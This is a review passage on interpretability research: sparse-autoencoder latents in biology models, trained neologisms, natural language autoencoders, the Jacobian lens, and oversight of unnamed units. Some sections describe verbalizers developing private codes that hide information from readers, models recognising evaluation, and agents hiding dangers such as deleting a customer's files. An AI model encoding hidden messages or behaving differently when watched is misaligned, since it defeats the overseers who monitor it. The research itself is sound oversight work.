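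*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* similarly studied what helps nanobodies (small antibody fragments) withstand heat. Latents active in heat-resistant nanobodies pointed to known causes, such as chemical bonds that hold the fragment together, and to amino acids that nobody had linked to stability. These amino acids remain candidate causes until someone replaces them and measures whether the nanobody becomes less stable. Experts still had to work out by hand what each latent meant.

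The published matches for genome models are also to familiar biology. According to *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* (2025), latents from Evo 2, a model of DNA, correlate with exons (the parts of a gene that cells keep when they make proteins), introns (the parts they cut out), and the patterns that gene-regulating proteins bind to. These matches help validate the method because biologists already know these features.

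### Testing descriptions of Boltz-1

Jedryszek and Crook studied Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein shapes, and treated each latent's description as a hypothesis to test. If a language model wrote that a latent responds to histidines that bind zinc, they checked whether the histidines that activate it are more likely to bind zinc than histidines in general. This comparison prevents a latent from passing only because it responds to the right amino acid.

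The researchers tested the 17 latents that had passed the intruder test. The descriptions named the right amino acid every time, which was easy because it was highlighted in the language model's input. The tests supported the descriptions' claims about the surrounding context in 11 of the 16 cases that could be tested. The input also included database notes about nearby parts of the proteins, so the check was not entirely independent, but excluding the proteins in the input did not change any of the 16 results.

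The clearest success was the latent for histidines in a three-letter motif. It responded to 9 of the 23 copies of the motif in the data, and the histidines that activated it were 114 times as likely to belong to the motif as histidines in general. Biologists already knew about this motif and the zinc-binding sites, so the study recovered only existing knowledge. It also didn't test whether Boltz-1 uses these latents when it predicts a protein's shape.

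Keeping only the latents that turn up again with other seeds could remove some of the most informative ones before anyone looking for unknown concepts examines them. Jedryszek and Crook found that this filter would have discarded the motif latent and all four zinc latents, but kept most of the latents that simply respond to one amino acid. They also checked whether different autoencoders had divided the same region of activation space in different ways, which could have explained the poor matches, but found no sign of this for these five latents.

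### A possible sign of Alzheimer's disease

The strongest case of an unnamed unit leading to a new scientific hypothesis comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes the company's work on Pleiades, a model that another company, Prima Mente, trained on human DNA and the chemical tags attached to it. With an added classifier, Pleiades can detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in blood.

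Goodfire's researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's last layer and calculated how much each latent contributed to the diagnosis. Nine latents accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked the length of the DNA fragments. The researchers had expected the chemical tags to matter most, because earlier studies had linked them to Alzheimer's. Other scientists had used fragment length to look for cancer but had not studied it systematically in Alzheimer's.

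To test the idea without the model, they built a simple classifier that used only measurements of fragment length. They selected 11 of 2,478 measurements using data from 81 people, then tested the classifier on 25 people from a different study. It scored 0.78, meaning it had a 78% chance of rating a random patient above a random healthy person. Similar classifiers based on the chemical tags or the types of cell the DNA came from scored 0.55 and 0.54, close to guessing. A classifier that used all three kinds of measurement scored 0.84.

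This is a much better check than asking whether the latents' labels sound plausible, because the new classifier doesn't use the latents and the test involved different patients. But 25 people is a very small sample. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and 0.29 to 0.79 for the chemical tags, so the apparent advantage of fragment length could be partly luck. Fragment length might also reflect how the researchers collected the samples, or another difference between patients and healthy people. The combined classifier scored only 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease, which suggests that it doesn't detect just any disease that damages the brain.

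On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. That seems premature until larger studies confirm the result. If they do, researchers will have learned something new about Alzheimer's from inside a model, but not a new concept. Biologists could already measure the length of a DNA fragment, and the nine latents gave them a reason to measure it in these patients.

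## Can new words be made for a model's concepts?

People often coin a word for something they keep encountering that no existing word describes well, as they did with "doomscrolling". Hewitt and colleagues argue in a 2025 position paper that researchers need to do the same for neural networks. They see interpretability as a communication problem in which people and models have different concepts, so each needs words for concepts that only the other has. Researchers have since trained new words in language models, asked the models what the words mean, and tested the answers.

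### What a new word is for

A familiar name such as "sentiment neuron" can mislead, so Hewitt and colleagues suggest adding a small M, for "machine", as a reminder that the model's concept may differ from the human one. People can also combine new words with existing ones. For example, if they had a word for a model's own standard of a good answer, they could ask for a short answer that meets that standard.

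A new word for a model's concept has to be at a useful level of abstraction, covering many cases but still ruling most things out. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one person's table would be too specific for anyone to use often, while "thing" conveys little because it applies to nearly everything. Hewitt and colleagues see the same two extremes in interpretability. A full record of a network's calculations is too detailed to help people understand it, while the statement that AlphaZero will give up material for a positional advantage is too general to help them control the program or know when to trust it.

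Critics could reply that English is sufficient because a long description can replace a missing word. Hewitt and colleagues accept that such a description may exist for any concept, but point out that it would be awkward to describe a house every time one wanted to mention it. This is a good argument for coining words, but it is about convenience and gives no reason to believe in alien concepts.

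### How to train a word

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) develops and tests a way to add new words for a model's concepts. A language model stores a vector, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. The researchers add one new token, whose embedding starts as a copy of the embedding of an ordinary word unrelated to the behaviour they want. They freeze the rest of the model, so training can change only the new embedding. When the new word is not in the prompt, the model behaves exactly as before.

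Each training example is a question followed by a request such as "Give me a ~short answer", where "~short" stands for the new token. The model receives only the token's embedding, so the letters give it no clue. Each question comes with one answer that shows the behaviour, $y_c$, and one ordinary answer, $y_r$. If $r(y)$ is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of an answer, the procedure minimises

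$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(r(y_c)-r(y_r))\big)-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,r(y_c)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The left-hand term rewards the model for favouring $y_c$ over $y_r$. The right-hand term rewards it for making $y_c$ more probable than before, so it cannot succeed just by making $y_r$ less probable. At the start, both changes are 0 and the loss is 1.39. If $\beta$ is 0.2 and training raises the first log-probability by 5 and lowers the second by 5, the loss falls to 0.44.

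The researchers then ask the model what the new word means, a step they call self-verbalization. The model has never seen a definition, so its answer may be made up. To check, they put the answer into the prompt in place of the new word, a test they call plug-in evaluation. For example, if the model gives "brief" as a synonym, they ask for "a brief answer" and measure whether the replies get shorter.

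### Asking for "a lack answer"

In an early experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word on single-sentence answers in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, then asked the model for ten synonyms. The list included "no", "absence" and "lack". Although "lack" seemed to have little to do with single sentences, adding "Give me a lack answer" to questions shortened Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. For example, its tiramisu recipe became "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The same request shortened the median reply from Gemini 2.5 Flash from 37 sentences to 4, even though that Google model had never received the trained word.

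Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that people would consider unrelated to the trained word but that produces the same behaviour in models. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a post about the work, asking Gemma for a single sentence does not produce the same terse style. "Lack" may therefore convey something about the trained word that "single-sentence" does not, although an ordinary word such as "terse" might too.

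Gemma's full reply makes the synonym look less insightful. The reply falsely described the new word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", gave a made-up pronunciation, and listed synonyms for that meaning. The synonym does shorten answers, but not to the training answers' average of 1.2 sentences. "Statement", a more ordinary synonym that Gemma gave later, reduced the average to 7.0 sentences.

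People might also understand the request. Someone asked for "a lack answer" might guess that it meant an answer with little in it, but the researchers didn't test this.

Other research makes machine-only synonyms more plausible. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) describes strings that look like noise to people but that language models can translate back into the ordinary sentences they were made from. The strings are therefore strange expressions of familiar meanings, and "lack" could similarly be a strange expression of brevity.

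### Seven behaviours

For a more systematic test, Hewitt and colleagues trained words for seven behaviours, using 2,100 examples for each, and tested them on 100 new questions. They measured how much each word closed the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training answers. For the single-sentence behaviour, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, the training answers averaged 1.2, and answers with the new word averaged 1.9, so the word closed (42.9 − 1.9)/(42.9 − 1.2), or 98 percent, of the gap.

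The researchers also put two kinds of self-verbalization back into the prompt: a single synonym, and a longer instruction that Gemini wrote after reading Gemma's replies to twelve questions about the word.

| Behaviour | New word | Long instruction | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | voluminous, 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | identical, 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | statement, 86% |
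| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | single, 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | unparalleled, 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | nonfunctional, 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | tiny, 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words clearly controlled the model. They also worked for more specific themes, such as islands or payments. On four of five themes, the new word did about as well as an English description of the theme.

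The 83 percent average for the long instructions probably overstates how well Gemma could describe its words, because many of its replies also displayed the behaviour. In one reply, Gemma wrongly described flattery answers as "almost robotic" and overly formal. But it complimented the user profusely in several others, and Gemini's instruction was to compliment the user. Gemini may have recognised the behaviour from these examples instead of learning it from Gemma's descriptions. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with "like", which Gemma used heavily in its replies.

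An instruction can also score well while describing a different behaviour. The training answers for the "wrong" word were meant to be factually wrong, but Gemini's instruction asked for random words, strings of characters and misspellings. Replies to that instruction scored higher for wrongness than the training answers did. The test measures only the outcome the researchers chose, so it can't show whether the instruction and the new word mean the same thing.

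In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) repeated the method on another model, Mistral 7B, and compared it with plain English instructions. For short answers, the new word closed 95.5 percent of the gap and the instruction closed 94.8 percent. For answers suited to children, the new word closed 69.2 percent and the instruction closed 85.7 percent. A trained word therefore offers little extra control when people can already say what they want.

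### Leftover meanings

Some of the odd synonyms may come from the word that supplied the starting embedding. Hewitt and colleagues started the new word for short answers with the embedding of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The new word for frequent use of "like" started with the embedding of "single", and Gemma offered "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". Asking for "an accurate answer" closed 27 percent of the gap for short answers, so the starting word had some of the intended effect before any training.

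This doesn't explain every synonym. The word for long answers also started from "accurate", but Gemma described it as "lengthy" and "extensive". Park and colleagues started their word for short answers from "general", and Mistral suggested "brief" and "succinct". Mistral also produced terms such as "poornessily" when describing the word for child-friendly answers. Park and colleagues suspect that these terms, which might look like names for a machine's concept, were confused attempts to write the new token.

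In a more recent experiment, Africa and Holmes (2026, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*) trained a new word for reckless advice about extreme sports in three models of about 30 billion parameters. In each model, the word started as a copy of "thing", and they compared the trained word with an untrained copy. They asked each model for the word's meaning 90 times. Qwen most often answered "imbalance" and occasionally gave more accurate answers, such as "risky" and "careless". Gemma's most common answers were "understand" and "lied". OLMo's were "entity" and "object", much the same as for the untrained copy.

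Yet the trained words worked well for recognition. All three models were at least 93 percent accurate on the sports words when Africa and Holmes asked them whether an answer contained the trait, or which of two answers contained more of it. A model can therefore apply a word correctly without being able to define it, much as people can recognise what activates a unit without being able to name it.

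*Prompt Waywardness* (2021) offers a possible explanation. It hypothesises that for any task, some vectors work nearly as well as the best one, even though the words closest to them are irrelevant or even contradictory to the task. If so, the words nearest to an embedding would be a poor guide to its effect. OLMo's trained embedding, for example, stayed close to "thing", but the model could use it to recognise reckless advice.

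The form of the training also affects whether a new word works as a name. In preliminary tests on two smaller models, Africa and Holmes found that words trained only with requests like "Give me a ~short answer" failed in 11 of 12 cases, because the model could not reliably recognise the behaviour or gave inconsistent answers when comparing two examples. Words trained with questions about the behaviour nearly always passed. Hewitt and colleagues had trained their words mainly with requests, which may be one reason the synonyms were so uneven.

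### Naming a behaviour is not discovering a concept

People chose all seven behaviours in advance and could already describe them in English. As with TCAV, whoever supplies the examples determines the concept. These experiments show that researchers can attach a new word to a known behaviour, but not that they can discover an unknown concept.

In one experiment from the position paper, the model had more influence over the word's meaning. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma write several answers to each question and score them, then trained a word for "good" on its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not good" in this sense, Gemma refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. Refusals were often among its lowest-scoring answers, so training had given the word part of a standard that nobody had spelled out. But the effect was small.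 Answers to "extremely good" requests averaged 3.8 out of 5, and answers to "extremely not good" requests averaged 3.2. The researchers could also have learned about the refusals by reading the low-scoring answers.

The most promising case is a new word for answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. People can measure this property but would struggle to say what such answers have in common. Hewitt and colleagues found that Gemma produced such an answer 67 percent of the time when the prompt used the new word, compared with 28 percent when it contained five examples instead. Training can therefore attach a word to a pattern that people have specified only by a measurement.

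Researchers could create a word for an unnamed unit by collecting texts that strongly activate it, pairing them with similar texts that barely activate it, and training the word on the difference. If the unit were number 4071, a user could then ask whether a contract contained "~4071", or request a summary with less of it. The word would make the unit easier to refer to, but another method would still have to find the unit first. Researchers would also have to check that the word tracked the unit itself and not something that usually accompanies it.

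Such words might also work in combination. Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026), in *Skill Neologisms*, trained separate words for different skills and found that a model could combine them without being trained on the combination. A user could therefore use words for several units in one request without understanding any of them.

### Learning a word by use

A person can use a word for a model's concept without understanding the concept. For example, someone could ask for a summary with less "~4071" and get a useful result without knowing what had changed. Hewitt and colleagues accept this, and think new words will help most with concepts that a person can nearly grasp alone and could learn with help. They think the chess grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero's examples were in that position.

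But people often use a word before they can define it. *Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) notes that children can start to connect a new word with its meaning after hearing it once or twice. Many adults use "irony" fairly well but could not define it, because they learned it from examples and other people's corrections. In the same way, "~4071" might begin as just a label and become an ordinary word with practice. The model could provide the corrections by saying whether new examples contain "~4071", if it recognises the concept as reliably as the models recognised reckless advice.

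People and the model could agree on clear examples of a word and still have different concepts. Tür and colleagues gave made-up names to pictured objects, altered the pictures, and asked people and models whether the names still applied. Both were more reluctant to use a name when the shape changed than when the texture did, but the models applied the names to some altered objects when people would not. A test of "~4071" would therefore need to include borderline cases and near misses.

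Hewitt and colleagues, Park and colleagues, and Africa and Holmes tested their trained words only on models. To find out whether people can learn such a word, researchers could compare learning from examples with learning from a description, as with the chess concepts, and add a control group. The first group would judge whether each of 100 texts contains "~4071" and see the model's answer after each. The control group would do the same with the answers shuffled, and a third group would study the description. All three groups would then judge 200 new texts, half of which contain "~4071" according to the model. The researchers would check the model's answers for these texts against the unit's activations.

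Suppose the groups scored 84, 51 and 62 percent. The first group's lead over the second would show that people had learned something from the verdicts, and its lead over the third would show that the description had left something out. If the third group also scored 84 percent, "~4071" might just be a shorter name for something English can already describe.

A stronger test would ask people to write their own texts containing "~4071" and check whether the texts activated the unit. If the first group could pass this test weeks later, on subjects the lessons had not covered, it would be reasonable to say they had learned the word, even if none of them could define it.

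## How much is lost when a model's activations are turned into English?

Researchers who train a new word for a model's concept must first choose the behaviour or unit that the word will stand for, but a natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't require this choice. It turns all the activations at one layer, for one token, into a few short passages of English, then rebuilds the activations from that text alone. Comparing the rebuilt activations with the originals gives a score for how much survived. The score doesn't show that whatever was lost can't be expressed in English.

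### From activations to text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method and used it on three of Anthropic's Claude models. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer is a full copy. It is given a fixed prompt to describe an activation list, with the list in place of one word's embedding, and it writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor is a copy cut off after the layer that the activations came from. It takes these passages as input, and a learned linear step converts its activations at the last token into an estimate of the original list.

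An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because the model has never received an activation from a middle layer in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start with supervised training. They cut off texts at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. Claude is given only the text, so its summaries are guesses about the activations.

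Reinforcement learning comes next. The verbalizer writes descriptions, the reconstructor turns each one into an estimate $\hat{h}$ of the original list $h$, and training makes a description more likely if its estimate is close. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to make better estimates from the descriptions it receives. Nothing in this procedure favours readable text. In some early runs without the supervised start, the descriptions became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. The reward therefore includes a penalty for drifting away from the original writing style. In simplified form, it is

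$$-\|h-\hat{h}\|^2 - \beta\,\text{KL},$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the verbalizer's probabilities for the next token have moved from those it had after supervised training, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

### What the score leaves open

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE). If $\bar{h}$ is the average activation list,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar{h}\|^2}.$$

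The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 for a perfect reconstructor and 0 for one that ignores the text and always returns the average. Suppose a layer has only two activations, and four texts give the lists (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The average is (0, 0), and each list's squared distance from it is 9 + 1 = 10. If the descriptions convey the first number but not the second, the estimates are (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and each has a squared error of 1. The FVE is then 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, even though the descriptions omit the second number entirely. If that number determines whether the model refuses a request, it is the more important of the two.

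Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report an FVE of around 0.3 to 0.4 after supervised training and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning. The final reconstructions therefore miss 20 to 40 percent of the variance. More training would probably recover some of this, but FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain requires multiplying the number of steps by about the same factor. Some of the missing variance is probably fine detail, since a description has fewer than 500 tokens to convey thousands of numbers. The rest could be noise that the model doesn't use, or could include alien concepts.

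The FVE can't distinguish these possibilities because it only adds up squared errors. In the example, the second number could represent a detail of punctuation, random variation or an alien concept, and the score would still be 0.9. To find out which, researchers would have to look for consistent structure in the difference between $h$ and $\hat{h}$, then test that structure causally, as they would any unnamed unit.

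The part that an NLA recovers is also hard to interpret. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained an NLA that reads the activations from 12 consecutive tokens and rebuilds those of the last one. Its FVE was about 0.8. They then trained a reconstructor that received the 12 tokens instead of a description, and it reached 0.64. A description can therefore recover much of the activations by quoting the text. The 12-token NLA's descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for a standard NLA.

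Quotation works because the reconstructor is a copy of the model's early and middle layers, so it can repeat much of the model's computation when given the same words. If the model derives an alien concept from a sentence, the reconstructor may derive it again from a quotation of that sentence. The FVE will then rise as if the concept had been described, although a person who reads the quotation learns nothing about it. Bazzani and Mossing don't consider quotation a major problem at present, because the NLA that quoted more did about as well on their other tests. But because of quotation, even an FVE of 1 would not show that everything in the activations can be described in English.

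### Changing a planned rhyme

The descriptions can still contain information about what a model will do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme before starting the second line. Earlier work had found the same kind of planning in another Claude model using different methods.

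To test this, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two results to the model's activations at the end of the line. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes.

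The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. Fully replacing the activations with the reconstruction from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier researchers had found the planning. The edited text also contained the word "mouse", so the change might simply have made that word more likely everywhere.

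A second experiment avoids this last problem. The model was told to give a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference to the activations, the model gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than after a random change. The edit didn't mention any particular number. This is good evidence that the description identified something that influenced the answer. In both experiments, though, the descriptions identified a familiar concept.

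### Finding an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reconstruction score tests the wrong thing. They imagine a description whose first clause says that the activations respond to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and whose second says that they are the model deciding to soften bad news. If the first clause is enough to reconstruct the activations, as it may be, then the score need not change when the second is deleted or replaced with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. In the terms used earlier, a good reconstruction supports the designation but does not test the interpretation.

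Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that a claim's truth affects how much it helps the reconstructor. Deleting true claims from the descriptions increased the error more than deleting false ones, although the results were too noisy to check individual claims. But deleting false claims related to the text also increased the error more than deleting unrelated false claims. Šekrst and Geld point out that one would expect this if claims help the reconstructor by being close to the right activations, whether or not they are true. All the deleted claims were about the text, so the experiment did not test claims about what the activations do.

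The NLAs' descriptions contain many false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims about a text's general theme were correct more often than claims about details. The rate of false claims stayed about the same during training, even as the FVE rose.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested how much the reconstruction depends on such details. The study changed 1,517 specific claims to false alternatives, one at a time, in descriptions from a publicly released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B. The original descriptions scored 0.84 for reconstruction, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only about 2 percent of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05, so the reconstruction rarely depended much on whether any single claim was true.

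Dingeto treats the 2 percent as a lower bound because the method has low sensitivity. In a control test where the activations were known to encode a topic, it recovered that topic only 28 percent of the time. But other tests suggest that general themes matter more than specific details. The score held up under paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words. Classifiers also recovered specific facts from the activations only about a third as well as the general subject. The verbalizer therefore probably made up many details that were never in the activations.

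A different problem appeared in small models trained on artificial stories, where Dingeto knew exactly what each activation list could contain. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, false statements that the reconstruction depended on. For instance, a verbalizer might write "key" whenever the story contained a lamp, and the reconstructor might learn to read "key" as "lamp". When Dingeto used a reconstructor that had not trained with the verbalizer, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent, while true claims still affected it.

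Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes in their own NLAs and found little evidence of any. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their passages or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly. These results make codes that rely on exact wording unlikely, but the tests could miss the kind that Dingeto found. If a description uses "key" to mean a lamp, its French translation will use the French word for "key", and a reconstructor that understands French could still decode it. However, Dingeto demonstrated such codes only in toy models, so it is unclear how common they are in NLAs for large models.

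Editing the description, the test that worked for the rhyme, partly answers these objections. Šekrst and Geld suggest editing a claim about what the activations do and checking whether the reconstruction changes. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score doesn't support the claim. If it changes, researchers can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations and see whether the model behaves as the edited claim predicts.

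This test is less conclusive for claims about a model's beliefs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions mentioned testing more often when the model was being evaluated, and less often when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. They conclude that the descriptions can reveal when a model recognises a test without saying so. Šekrst and Geld reply that activations that only tracked how artificial a prompt looked would change in the same way. The model may believe it is being tested, or "belief" may just be the most familiar description of a different kind of state.

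### What the autumn 2026 tests found

Two studies from autumn 2026 show that the descriptions depend systematically on the activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) did arithmetic with the activations of four models. The classic example is to subtract the activations for "man" from those for "king" and add those for "woman". The verbalizer received only the result and no text. At the most informative token, its descriptions named the expected word, such as "queen", 80 to 87 percent of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. In cases where the added word alone never led the verbalizer to the expected word, the combination still did so 77 to 82 percent of the time.

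Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions can reveal things that a model doesn't report when asked. They asked Qwen3-8B to read texts and identify a blog author's age group, the period when a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. They then asked the same questions but replaced the texts with NLA descriptions of the model's activations. Across 32 ways of wording the questions, the model was nearly always more accurate with the descriptions. The activations evidently contained information that the model didn't use when it answered from the text.

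The results were less encouraging for a question about causes. Bazzani and Mossing gave the model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint and kept the ones it answered wrongly. Another model then judged from the NLA's description whether the hint had caused the mistake. Neither their changes to the NLA nor training beyond the first 100 steps improved performance. They suspect that the activations contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. If so, even an accurate description of those activations could not answer the question.

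More training can also make an NLA's descriptions less informative to a person, even as its FVE rises. Scores on every test improved during the first 100 of 500 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written and how the model had solved a mathematics problem, though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training replaced this information with details that helped the reconstructor more.

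Some of the losses have remedies. A standard NLA reads only one layer, so it can miss information that is clearer in other layers. When Bazzani and Mossing added a concept to the model's activations at layer 12, their NLA for layer 24 described the concept more reliably when given activations from layer 12 or 18. They also trained a version that reads 28 layers together, and it performed about as well as the standard NLA, or better, on their other tests.

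They also reduced false claims by having Claude check the descriptions against the text and reward accurate ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague, so they limited it to 50 extra steps at the end. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes reducing false claims by training on preferences between descriptions.

Dingeto's solution is to change how the model under study is trained, using small classifiers to reward it for keeping chosen facts easy to read from its activations. In the artificial stories, new verbalizers stated these facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. In Pythia 160M, the verbalizer's accuracy on the chosen facts rose from near zero to about 45 percent. But someone has to choose the facts beforehand, so this method can't be used for a concept nobody knows about. Claude's checks have a similar limit,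 because they can confirm only what the text shows. Bazzani and Mossing's instructions give no reward or penalty for claims about the model's inner state.

### The Jacobian lens

An NLA learns to describe activations, whereas the Jacobian lens calculates which words they make the model more likely to say. Anthropic researchers introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They measured how a small change in each activation at a given layer affects the final layer, both for the current token and for later ones, and averaged the effects over 1,000 texts:

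$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t .$$

Multiplying an activation list by $J_\ell$, then by the matrix that the model normally uses to choose its next token, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose a layer has two activations, with values 2 and 1. If increasing them by 1 typically raises the score for "soccer" by 0.5 and 0.1 respectively, "soccer" scores 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.1. If the corresponding effects for "rugby" are 0.2 and 0.3, it scores 0.7. The lens would therefore rank "soccer" higher, even if the model is not about to say either word. (The full method also rescales the activations before the last step.)

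Each token has its own lens direction, and typically about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once. Together they account for at most 10 percent of the variance in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations, but they have a disproportionate effect on what the model reports. The researchers took concept vectors for things like sports and countries and split each one into a part made from lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically contained 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance. They asked the model to think of an item and name it, then tried to use each part to swap that item for another. With both changes scaled to the same size, the lens part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the remainder.

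This result shows why the FVE is a poor guide to importance. A reconstruction could recover more than 90 percent of a concept's variance and still lose the part that controls the model's reports about that concept.

Models also use information that does not pass through the lens directions. In one experiment, researchers replaced the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language and "Victor Hugo" when asked for a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another experiment, the model broke lines of text at about the right length, although no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and changing them changed the answer.

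In one of the outside commentaries Anthropic invited on the paper, interpretability researcher Neel Nanda independently replicated some of its findings on a model with public weights.

The other 90 percent or more of the variance may still represent ordinary concepts. Spanish and line length are ordinary concepts, even when the model uses them without the lens directions. The researchers also found that the sparse autoencoder latents least aligned with the lens mostly handled syntax and other routine processing. An NLA isn't limited to describing the 10 percent, because its verbalizer receives the whole activation list. The descriptions that helped Qwen3-8B with authors and books show that an NLA can reveal information the model doesn't report when asked.

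The lens cannot display an alien concept directly, because each of its directions corresponds to an existing token. Even a familiar phrase such as "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to score whole phrases, but the candidates are still text. At some tokens, the highest-ranked words made no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether these words reflect noise, concepts with no single-token name, or something real that they failed to recognise. A reader who sees an odd list of words can at least tell that something needs explaining.

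### The nearest familiar description

An NLA would probably hide an alien concept behind fluent text. The verbalizer is first trained to imitate summaries written in ordinary terms, and the penalty discourages it from moving far from that style. It always has to write a description, and it has no established way to indicate that part of the activations can't be described well. Blasi Núñez and colleagues made some activation lists by arithmetic rather than from real text, and even these produced readable descriptions.

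The score can reward this substitution. Suppose the direction for an alien concept has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the direction for "cautious tone". If the verbalizer writes "cautious tone" and the reconstructor returns the best-fitting multiple of that direction, it recovers 0.8² = 64 percent of the concept's variance. Omitting the concept would recover none, so training favours the familiar phrase. The remaining 36 percent might be what distinguishes the concept from caution, but its loss would appear only as a slightly lower FVE, combined with all the other errors.

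Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting general themes over details, especially when the themes recur across several tokens. This helps filter out random inventions, but it could make a systematic mistake more convincing. If the verbalizer wrote "cautious tone" every time the alien concept was active, the phrase would recur, fit the text reasonably well and improve the reconstruction. Someone checking the model would then have less reason to investigate than if they had found an unlabelled latent with puzzling examples.

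Researchers could measure this risk by inventing a distinction that takes a page of English to describe exactly, training a small model to use it, and then training an NLA on that model. Readers would use the NLA's descriptions to predict how the model handles new inputs. If the descriptions sounded clear and scored well for reconstruction, but the readers' predictions failed wherever the invented distinction differed from the nearest familiar one, the descriptions would have obscured the invented distinction.

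## What can overseers do with a unit they cannot name?

Overseers, such as a developer's safety team, an outside auditor or a regulator, decide whether a model is fit to use and what it may do. Most of their tests are for behaviour that already has a name, such as deception, sabotage or power-seeking, and could miss a danger that depends on a distinction nobody has thought of. Overseers can still measure an unnamed unit, watch it, and restrict the model when the unit is active, but it is harder to decide how much action those measurements justify.

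### What named tests can miss

To test for deception, researchers have to define it, build a situation that gives a model an incentive to deceive, and decide which responses count as deceptive. The results show how the model behaves in that situation, but not whether the researchers' list of dangers is complete. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that an agent's choices might depend on an internal variable that combines factors such as oversight, the available tools and progress on the task, and that matches no human motive.

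The harm from a variable that overseers cannot name would often still be easy to recognise, for example if it led an agent to delete a customer's files. An ordinary test might catch the deletion by chance, but overseers would have no good way to predict when it would happen again.

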